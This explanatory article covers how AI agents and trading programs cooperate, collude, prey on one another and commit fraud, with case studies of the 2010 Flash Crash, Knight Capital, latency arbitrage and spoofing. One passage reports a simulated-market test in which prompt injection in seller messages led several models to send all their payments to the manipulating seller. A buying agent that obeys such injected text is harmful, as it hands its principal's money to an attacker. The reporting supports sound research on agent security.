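# Cooperation, predation and fraud among AI agents in markets

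## What is a market of AI agents, and how can its members cooperate or prey on one another?

An agent market is a market in which computer programs act for the buyers, the sellers or both. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market for research, a customer might ask for a restaurant that serves empanadas and agua fresca and has free parking. The customer's program searches a catalogue of restaurants and writes to several of them to ask about the menu and parking. The restaurants' programs reply with answers and offers. The customer's program then chooses an offer, places the order and pays, and this can all happen without a human reading the messages.

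Each of these programs is an AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions such as bidding, messaging or paying without approval of each step. The agents discussed here usually run on language models. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The diner and the restaurant's owner are separate principals whose interests only partly overlap. Both want the sale, but they want different prices, and only the owner knows whether the parking is really free.

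### How much agents buy and sell

Microsoft's diners and restaurants are synthetic. In real shops, purchases with an agent on each side are still rare, which is easy to miss because published figures on "AI shopping" combine very different things. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, separates three of them in its data page *Agentic BFCM* (2026): visits by people who clicked through from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent itself placed.

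Broad estimates of AI-driven commerce are large and vary widely. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts it at just under $50 billion in 2026, roughly 3% of US online sales. Salesforce, a business software company, forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion, over a fifth, of the $357 billion in worldwide spending in Cyber Week, the sales period around Thanksgiving that ends on Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The two figures cover different places and periods, but a gap that wide suggests that forecasters choose their own definitions of "driven by AI". Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) gives firmer numbers. Visits to US retail sites from AI sources rose 91% in a year, and those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than others did. However, Adobe counts people who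 click a link, so in these purchases the AI made a recommendation and a person paid.

Agents that pay account for far less shopping. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to the *New York Times*. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier, a ratio of about one dollar in 2,000. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the agents' share at about one order in 6,150. These figures are unofficial and calculated on different bases, but the two shares are of the same order of magnitude.

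On Forter's network, agents placed 197 times as many orders in Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, and their average order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter doesn't report agents' share of all orders, so the multiple probably reflects the small number of agent orders in 2025 as much as the number in 2026.

Lack of trust seems to be one thing limiting the use of AI shopping agents. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Their caution looks reasonable. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Shops are hesitant too, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

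The line between recommending and paying is itself blurred. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses and recommends | Take every action |
| 1, supervised | Carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits | Approve exceptions |
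| 2, delegated | Carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy | Review from time to time |
| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or operation | Set goals and constraints only |

Many shopping agents are near the bottom of this scale. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Link, a digital wallet that gives an agent a one-time card. At launch, the owner had to approve every request before the agent received the card, so a person still decided whether to pay.

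Even a fully autonomous buyer usually faces an ordinary website. In the week of Black Friday, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through the store's own pages, where the agent filled in the forms as a human shopper would. The closest thing to a count of real trade between agents is just over $3 million on Virtuals, a blockchain platform where agents hire and pay one another. Mao and colleagues caution that nobody has audited this figure, and the trades had no escrow or verification. So the evidence on agents dealing with agents comes mainly from experiments and from finance. In one experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic's agents traded real goods on behalf of its staff. In finance, programs have long traded against programs, and in 2010 their interacting orders produced a flash crash, a very fast fall in prices that mostly reversed within minutes.

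### Cooperation, collusion, predation and fraud

Cooperation is dealing that leaves each party better off than it would otherwise have been. For example, a restaurant's agent truthfully tells a customer's agent that parking is free, the customer's agent orders, and both the restaurant and the customer gain. This can work well. In Microsoft's experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses, several of the stronger models came close to the best possible result for customers when they started from a short list of good matches.

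Collusion is cooperation among sellers that keeps prices above the competitive level. It is tacit when the sellers have no agreement. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp to a total of ten customers a day, and each lamp costs $10 to supply. Competition would push the price down to about $10. If both shops keep the price at $11 and split the customers evenly, each earns $5 a day.

Predation is profiting from another trader's forced position, slowness or error instead of offering a better trade. Microsoft found that most of the models it tested accepted the first offer they received at least 80% of the time, without waiting for others. A restaurant that noticed this error could win the order without lying, by instantly sending a mediocre offer.

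Fraud is profiting by deceiving another party about what is offered or who offers it. For example, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that AI assistants steered shoppers towards online shops that scammers had set up with AI.

Collusion is the odd one of the four because, between the two colluders, it is cooperation. The two lamp sellers each give up a quick gain, and both do better as a result. Their $10 a day comes from ten customers who each pay a dollar more. Another customer, who would have paid $10.50, goes home without a lamp, and nobody gains from that loss. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, so we can't judge whether a market is healthy by whether its agents cooperate.

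*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides what can go wrong among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two buying agents of one firm each leave an order to the other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when a buyer and a seller haggle until a deal that suited both falls through. Collusion is cooperation in a setting where it is unwelcome, such as a market. Predation and fraud have no separate category and fit best under conflict.

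Well-behaved agents may not produce a well-behaved market. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. For example, an agent perfectly loyal to a dishonest restaurant would help it cheat more effectively.

### Hidden quality

Fraud depends on information asymmetry, in which one side of a trade, usually the seller, knows the quality of the goods and the other does not. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* showed that this asymmetry can destroy a market even if nobody lies.

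Akerlof's example was used cars. Suppose that cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, because the trade would benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at one price. At $2,000, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays the price. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody trades.

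Akerlof also listed institutions that keep such markets working, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Agents might help too. Microsoft's researchers expect them to narrow the gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers, because an agent can question more sellers than a human shopper would take the time to ask. This helps only to the extent that the answers are true, and an agent that asks 300 restaurants about parking hasn't verified what any of them told it.

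### Why traders keep their word, or their cartel

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation fails. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent. The two lamp sellers face nearly the same problem on any single day, since a shop that undercuts by a cent takes all ten customers:

| | B holds at $11 | B undercuts |
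|---|---|---|
| **A holds at $11** | A earns $5, B earns $5 | A earns $0, B earns about $10 |
| **A undercuts** | A earns about $10, B earns $0 | Both earn about $0 |

A never does worse by undercutting, and does better if B holds its price. (In a strict prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by undercutting whatever B did.) If the shops met only once, the price should fall to cost.

Repetition changes the sum. Let each seller follow a simple rule: hold the price until somebody undercuts, and from then on sell at cost for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar due tomorrow. It covers both impatience and the chance that the business ends before tomorrow comes. A seller who holds earns

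5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ),

while a seller who undercuts earns $10 once and nothing afterwards. Holding pays when 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, that is, when δ is at least 1/2. With n sellers each one's daily share is 10/n and the temptation is still 10, so holding pays when δ is at least 1 − 1/n. For ten sellers that means 0.9, for a hundred 0.99. Large cartels are harder to sustain.

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. At 5% annual interest, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.98 cents today, so on interest alone even a cartel of several thousand shops would meet its threshold. The greater obstacles are whether the sellers will keep meeting and how soon they notice a price cut. If noticing takes k days, the undercutter collects $10 on each of those days, and the condition for two sellers becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With δ at 0.9, the arrangement can hold if noticing takes six days, but not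 if it takes seven. Meeting the condition makes it possible to hold the price but doesn't guarantee it, because two shops that both expect a price war will start one.

The same arithmetic applies to an honest shop. It can earn $5 a day from customers who come back, or take $10 once for goods it never sends, after which nobody buys from it again. The threshold is again 1/2. The same condition therefore sustains both honest dealing and cartels. This complicates remedies, because letting traders watch one another more closely, or keeping them together for longer, may well strengthen both.

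### What changes when the traders are software

Speed is the obvious difference. A pricing program can check a rival's price every few minutes, which cuts the delay k from days to almost nothing, so a seller gains little by undercutting. Speed does less to support honest dealing, because a buyer often discovers a cheat only when the parcel fails to arrive.

An agent can also get a new identity for almost nothing. A dishonest shop that can reopen tomorrow under a new name takes its $10 today and still earns $5 a day afterward. It ends up $5 ahead of the honest shop at *every* discount factor, so the threat of losing customers no longer deters it. New names do less to undermine a cartel, because a price war hurts every seller, whatever name it uses. Easy access to new names also weakens reputation systems, in which buyers judge a seller by public ratings of its past dealings. In a Sybil attack,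 one party operates many identities that appear independent and can use them all to praise the same shop.

Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of instances. Agent shopping is already concentrated. In the last full week of November, Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, and the top three agents placed 90%. A trick that works on one instance of an agent is likely to work on its other instances. If the buyer and seller run the same model, the seller can also test its pitch on a copy of the buyer.

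A seller's pitch to an AI agent is text, and so are the agent's instructions. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Microsoft tested prompt injection alongside older methods such as invented awards and fake reviews. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulating seller. The two small models also paid more to sellers that only invented credentials. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the test shows that a buyer's vulnerability to manipulation can depend heavily on which model they use.

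## How have trading algorithms crashed markets that nobody meant to crash?

A market of trading programs can fail even if none of them colludes, cheats or preys on another. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about a quarter of an hour. No news explained either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points and regained nearly all of them.

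The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account in a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds a study of trading records that identify the account on each side of every trade. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the joint report drew on an early draft of their paper, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

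### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. For each point the index rises, the holder of one contract gains $50 and the seller loses $50. At that day's prices, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a fall. Prices had been swinging all day on bad news from Europe, and buyers were already scarce. The company left the selling to an algorithm, with the sole instruction to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute. It set no minimum price or minimum time for the sale.

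Tying sales to volume is usually sensible, because heavy trading tends to mean many buyers, so a seller can sell more without pushing the price down. The rule fails when volume is not a good measure of how much buyers want to buy.

That link broke because some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold anything for long. They soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

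All this passing around counted as volume. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, 73,880 contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, and in 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion.

Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. With so few buyers left, small sales moved the price a long way. CME's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told a Senate committee that the index future dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. By then it had fallen 5.1% since 2:32, nearly all of it after 2:42.

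At that moment, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumed with an auction. The price then steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

By then, the fall had reached the share market. Arbitrageurs are traders who profit from price gaps between similar assets. As the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold the equivalent shares, or shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This brought more buyers to the E-mini, but it also passed the selling on to shares.

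Prices of individual shares were most extreme after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 in about four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices were possible because some dealers kept placeholder quotes at absurd levels, such as a penny, that they never expected anyone to use. Once all the serious offers to buy had gone, sell orders were filled at the placeholder prices. Many of those orders came from small investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if the price dropped.

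### How volume and price feed on each other

To see how the loop works, suppose a simplified market in which other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. A large seller starts selling 9% of the previous minute's volume each minute, and fast traders pass each of its contracts around, so it changes hands 15 times within the minute. Buyers who intend to keep their contracts will take 1,000 a minute at the current price, and the price must fall by one point for every 500 contracts beyond that.

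| Minute | Large seller sells | Total volume | Price at end of minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,100.0 |
| 1 | 900 | 23,500 | 1,100.0 |
| 2 | 2,115 | 41,725 | 1,097.8 |
| 3 | 3,755 | 66,329 | 1,092.3 |
| 4 | 5,970 | 99,544 | 1,082.3 |

The first minute seems normal because buyers who keep their contracts take all 900. But traders passing contracts among themselves more than double the volume, so the seller doubles its sales in the next minute and the price starts to fall.

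Whether the loop runs away depends on how many times each contract changes hands. Call that number h. Each minute's volume is then

V(t) = 10,000 + 0.09 × h × V(t − 1).

If h is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 contracts a minute and the seller's own sales at about 1,640, so the price falls at a steady rate of a little over a point a minute. Once h exceeds about 11, each minute's extra volume produces even more extra volume in the next, and sales grow until something outside the loop stops them.

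Either of two changes to the instruction would have prevented this. A seller told to sell a fixed 900 contracts a minute would not have moved the price in this example, though it would have needed 83 minutes to sell 75,000. A seller told not to sell below 1,095 would have stopped during the third minute.

The example leaves out another feedback loop in the real market. Falling prices drove buyers away, so each extra contract sold pushed the price down more than the one before.

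### Did fast traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded in the three days before the crash and on the day itself. They classified sixteen as high-frequency traders, and these accounted for 34% of trading volume before the crash and 29% on the day.

These traders were too small to absorb the selling. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. A larger group of slower middlemen, whom the researchers call market makers, never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term investors as a group sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs, who could sell shares at the same time.

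The researchers then tested whether the fast traders had changed their behavior when prices fell. They measured how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, and found almost no change from the previous three days, although the market makers' behavior did change.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of the paper that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In normal trading, these firms often buy or sell the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moves. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the selling to standing buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before a price drop. This habit can be harmless on a calm day, but it speeds up the fall when prices are already dropping.

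The fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts quickly shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. That was a small number compared with the 75,000-contract sell order, but nearly twice the 1,050 or so contracts that buyers still wanted at the end. The evidence suggests that the fast traders worsened the imbalance's effect on prices but didn't create the imbalance. How much worse they made it is unclear. The researchers wrote in 2014 that they could not measure the cost to slower traders because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

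### Disagreements with the official account

CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on the large seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume. It made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

These figures are weak evidence that the algorithm had little effect. In the example above, the large seller never accounts for more than 6% of volume but causes the entire fall. Its share is low because the fast traders' reselling inflates the total, and because its 9% target is based on the previous minute, when volume was lower. It is better to compare the algorithm's sales on the way down, about 35,000 contracts, with the net imbalance among longer-term investors, which was about 34,000. Without the algorithm, and if everyone else had traded as they did, these investors'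 buying and selling would have been close to even. CME also had a stake in the question because it ran the market where the crash began.

Aldrich and colleagues broadly agree with the regulators about the large seller. They examined every change in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, to the millisecond. They found that a large order sold in this way while traders were nervous was enough to explain the fall. In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The researchers found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash.

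The researchers also question why prices recovered. Reports of trades in SPY had been arriving later and later since the crash started, so anyone relying on them saw out-of-date prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labeling these reports as late, and prices turned upward immediately afterward. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to tell whether the pause, the labeling or both helped prices recover. The researchers call their observations on the delay "preliminary and tenuous", but they are still a reason not to treat this one case as proof that such a pause works.

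Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, place the weak point in the link between markets. In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down just before the crash, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in the E-mini market alone. At one point, traders could buy E-minis for over 1% less than the price at which SPY was selling, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close almost at once. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at bad prices, and describes it as a victim of the crash.

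These accounts conflict less than their differences in emphasis suggest. The crash could have required a large careless order, fast resale, vanishing buyers and a broken link between markets, with none of them enough alone. We can't test this directly because nobody can rerun the day with one of them removed.

### Knight Capital: one faulty program

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, had a different kind of failure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

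Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked how many shares had been bought or sold and stopped the router once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the code and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second person checked the work.

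When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

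Knight had several chances to stop this. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

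In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading, and prices moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. This was the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

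### Faulty programs and sound ones

Knight's router was faulty and would have sent too many orders in any market. A test with a single customer order could have exposed the error. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the event.

Waddell & Reed's algorithm had no such defect and sold 9% of recent trading volume, as instructed. The fast traders' programs limited their holdings, as their owners intended, and the arbitrageurs' programs bought what was cheap and sold what was expensive. Testing each program alone would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from the programs reacting to one another's trades. A bank or exchange can check its own software for errors like Knight's, but no firm could have seen the whole 2010 loop in its own code.

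Whether the instruction to ignore price was safe depended on what everyone else's programs were doing. It could have been harmless on a day with more buyers. A price limit would probably still have helped.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which began selling it as instructed, in portions meant to last the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended.

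Share sales by a Citigroup trader in the UK caused a flash crash in European shares, as Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) reports. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and found its real-time monitoring ineffective. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaking a rule that firms must have effective controls on algorithmic trading, according to the regulator's *Final Notice* (2024). The algorithm sold the shares in portions, which limited the damage by giving people time to react, but it had no way to detect that an order to sell $189 billion of shares in a day was probably a mistake.

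Prices can also jump suddenly. On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within about 12 minutes. A joint study by five US agencies found no single cause. As in 2010, investigators had detailed trading records but couldn't explain the whole event by one program or order.

### Would language-model traders herd?

The programs in these cases followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model can consider context, so it might notice that an order for $189 billion makes no sense, or that volume is rising while buyers are disappearing. The worry is that many such agents might reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

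In economics, a trader herds when it follows the crowd against its own information. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested language models for this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated laboratory experiments, originally done with people, in which traders take turns to buy or sell an asset. Each trader has a private hint about the asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their own hints and made more rational choices than people had. But when explicitly told to maximize profit, they could be led to follow the crowd in cases where that was the best choice.

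This is good news about imitation. It is less informative about crashes, because each trader in the experiment had its own hint, whereas most traders in a real market see the same prices and news. Agents that run on the same model may interpret these in the same way and all sell at once, even without imitating one another.

Something similar may have happened in 2010 with much simpler programs. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the firms buying from Waddell & Reed used similar algorithms, so their behavior became strongly correlated and pushed prices in the same direction. Kirilenko and colleagues' results partly fit this account, because the fast traders all kept their holdings small and so could not all keep buying for long.

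Shared judgment can have a large effect even if no agent becomes more likely to sell. Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of selling in a given minute. If they decide independently, about 10 sell, and more than 25 almost never do. If they all share one model's judgment, usually nobody sells, but in about one minute out of ten all 100 do, and buyers suddenly face 100 sellers. The average number of sellers per minute is 10 in both cases.

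Real agents would fall in between, since their principals give them different goals, budgets and limits. How close they come to the second case depends partly on how many models are in use. If trading becomes as concentrated in a few agents as agent shopping already is, thousands of market participants could be relying on only a few independent judgments about when to sell.

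## How do trading programs profit at one another's expense?

On ordinary days, some trading programs make money because others are slow, react predictably or have to sell, though the 2010 market crash did not require any program to prey on another. The best-measured example is the race to trade on out-of-date prices.

### Picking off stale quotes

On most exchanges, some traders post standing offers to buy or sell, called quotes, and others trade against them. Quotes let investors trade at once, but posting them is risky because a quote stays open until its owner cancels it, even if the price has moved. Traders call an outdated quote stale.

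Suppose a firm in London offers to sell 200 shares at £5.00. The S&P 500 future jumps in Chicago, and every firm with a fast connection can work out that the shares are now worth £5.01. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, while several rivals send orders to buy at £5.00. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains £2 at the seller's expense through what is called latency arbitrage, or sniping.

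A firm offering shares can lose them to snipers before it cancels its offer, even if it is as fast as they are. If seven equally fast firms react to the same news, one tries to cancel and the other six try to buy, so a sniper gets the shares about six times in seven. None of them has secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the profit to the design of the exchange, which handles messages one at a time, so somebody always comes first.

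Investors end up paying for sniping through the spread, the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell. If snipers cost a firm £2 on one trade in ten, it must earn about 22p more on each of the other nine to break even.

Sniping was hard to measure because ordinary exchange data leave out orders that arrive too late to change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include its replies to failed orders. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the records. They covered the shares of 350 large UK companies over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

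The researchers counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order, and at least one attempt had to succeed and another fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader couldn't have been reacting to the first. The maximum gap varied with the exchange's response time, but was typically about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

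By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance can't explain this many, because if messages had arrived at random, two that might look like a race would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day.

In races between trading programs, the winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

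A typical race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in around a fifth of races. But there were about 71,000 races a day, worth an estimated total of roughly £60 million a year in UK shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they took money from slower firms.

The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

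| | Narrowest window (50 microseconds) | Main estimate | Widest window (3,000 microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Fall in trading costs if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Profits from races in shares worldwide, 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are rougher than the British ones because they apply the 2015 London rate to trading everywhere, without adjusting for differences between markets. They also exclude futures, bonds and currencies, so the total for all markets could be larger.

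### Why firms keep buying speed

Firms have paid for microwave links between financial centers, space next to exchanges' computers, and trading programs built into hardware. To see why they can't stop spending, suppose two equally fast firms split $100 million a year from sniping. A faster link costs $30 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and keeps $70 million instead of $50 million. The other firm earns nothing, so it buys the link too. They then split the $100 million evenly again, but each keeps only $20 million after paying for its link.

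Neither trader can safely cancel its link, because the other would then take everything. An earlier version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* calls this a prisoner's dilemma built into the market's design. The two lamp sellers face a problem with the same structure, but their competition benefits customers, while the traders' competition mostly leads to spending on equipment.

Budish and colleagues tested whether competition reduces the profit available from price gaps between the E-mini future and the SPY fund. As firms became faster, the median gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the available profit stayed the same, according to a Richmond Fed summary. The researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

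Companies that sell fast connections do well, and so do the few firms that stay ahead. Aquilina and colleagues point out that both groups have a strong incentive to keep the market as it is.

### Orders meant to be canceled

A sniper reacts to real news faster than others. A spoofer creates false news with orders that it means to cancel.

This works because many trading programs use the order book to predict prices. If offers to sell far outnumber offers to buy, the price will probably fall, so these programs lower their quotes. Suppose a trader sells 100 E-mini contracts at 1,100.00 and then places orders to sell another 3,000 slightly above the current price. Other programs detect the apparent selling pressure and the price drops to 1,099.50. The trader buys back the 100 contracts and cancels the 3,000. At $50 a point, the profit is $2,500.

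If the price rises and somebody buys the 3,000 contracts, the trader would lose $150,000 for every further point it rises. Spoofers therefore keep their false orders slightly away from the current price and use programs to move them whenever the price gets close.

Navinder Sarao, the London trader accused of contributing to the 2010 crash, used a program like this. US authorities alleged that on 6 May 2010 it kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market for more than two hours, at times a fifth or more of all the sell orders there. He made about $879,000 that day. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

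His guilt doesn't settle whether he helped cause the Flash Crash. He may have contributed, because such a large block of apparent selling could have scared off buyers when they were already scarce. However, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steep part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many days when nothing crashed. Some buyers may have stayed away after his orders disappeared, but these facts and Aldrich and colleagues' order-book evidence suggest that his part was small at most.

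Spoofing can be costly without causing a crash. In 2020 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million for years of spoofing by its traders in metals and US government bonds. About $312 million of this was compensation for losses in the market. That figure covers only one bank's known cases, so it is a poor guide to total losses from spoofing. Nobody can reliably count spoofing from the order book alone, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders and the difference is in their intent.

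### Trading against a forced seller

Other traders can exploit a trader who must sell, even if every order in the market is genuine. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen showed theoretically that when a large trader has to sell, others who know this can profit by selling too and buying back later.

Suppose a share trades at $100, every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by $1, and every 1,000 bought raises it by $1. A fund must sell 10,000 shares to repay a loan. If nobody else trades, the price falls from $100 to $90, and the fund gets an average of $95 a share, or $950,000.

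Now suppose a predator learns of the sale and sells 5,000 shares first:

| Step | Price moves | Average price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator sells 5,000 | $100 to $95 | $97.50 | Predator receives $487,500 |
| Fund sells 10,000 | $95 to $85 | $90.00 | Fund receives $900,000 |
| Predator buys 5,000 | $85 to $90 | $87.50 | Predator pays $437,500 |

The predator gains $50,000, the same amount the fund loses. The price ends at $90 with or without a predator, but with one it first drops to $85.

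That extra drop can force other funds to sell. A second fund's lender might require it to sell whenever the price falls below $88. The first fund's sale alone would not push the price that low, but the predator's selling does, so the second fund has to sell too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that a trader can profit from setting off a crisis like this, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets. The theory also implies that buyers disappear when a seller needs them most, because the traders best able to buy gain more by selling first.

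Predatory trading is difficult to measure because predators look much like anyone else who sells when prices are falling. The fast traders who sold just before the pause in 2010 might have been exploiting the large seller, but they might equally have been getting rid of contracts they no longer wanted.

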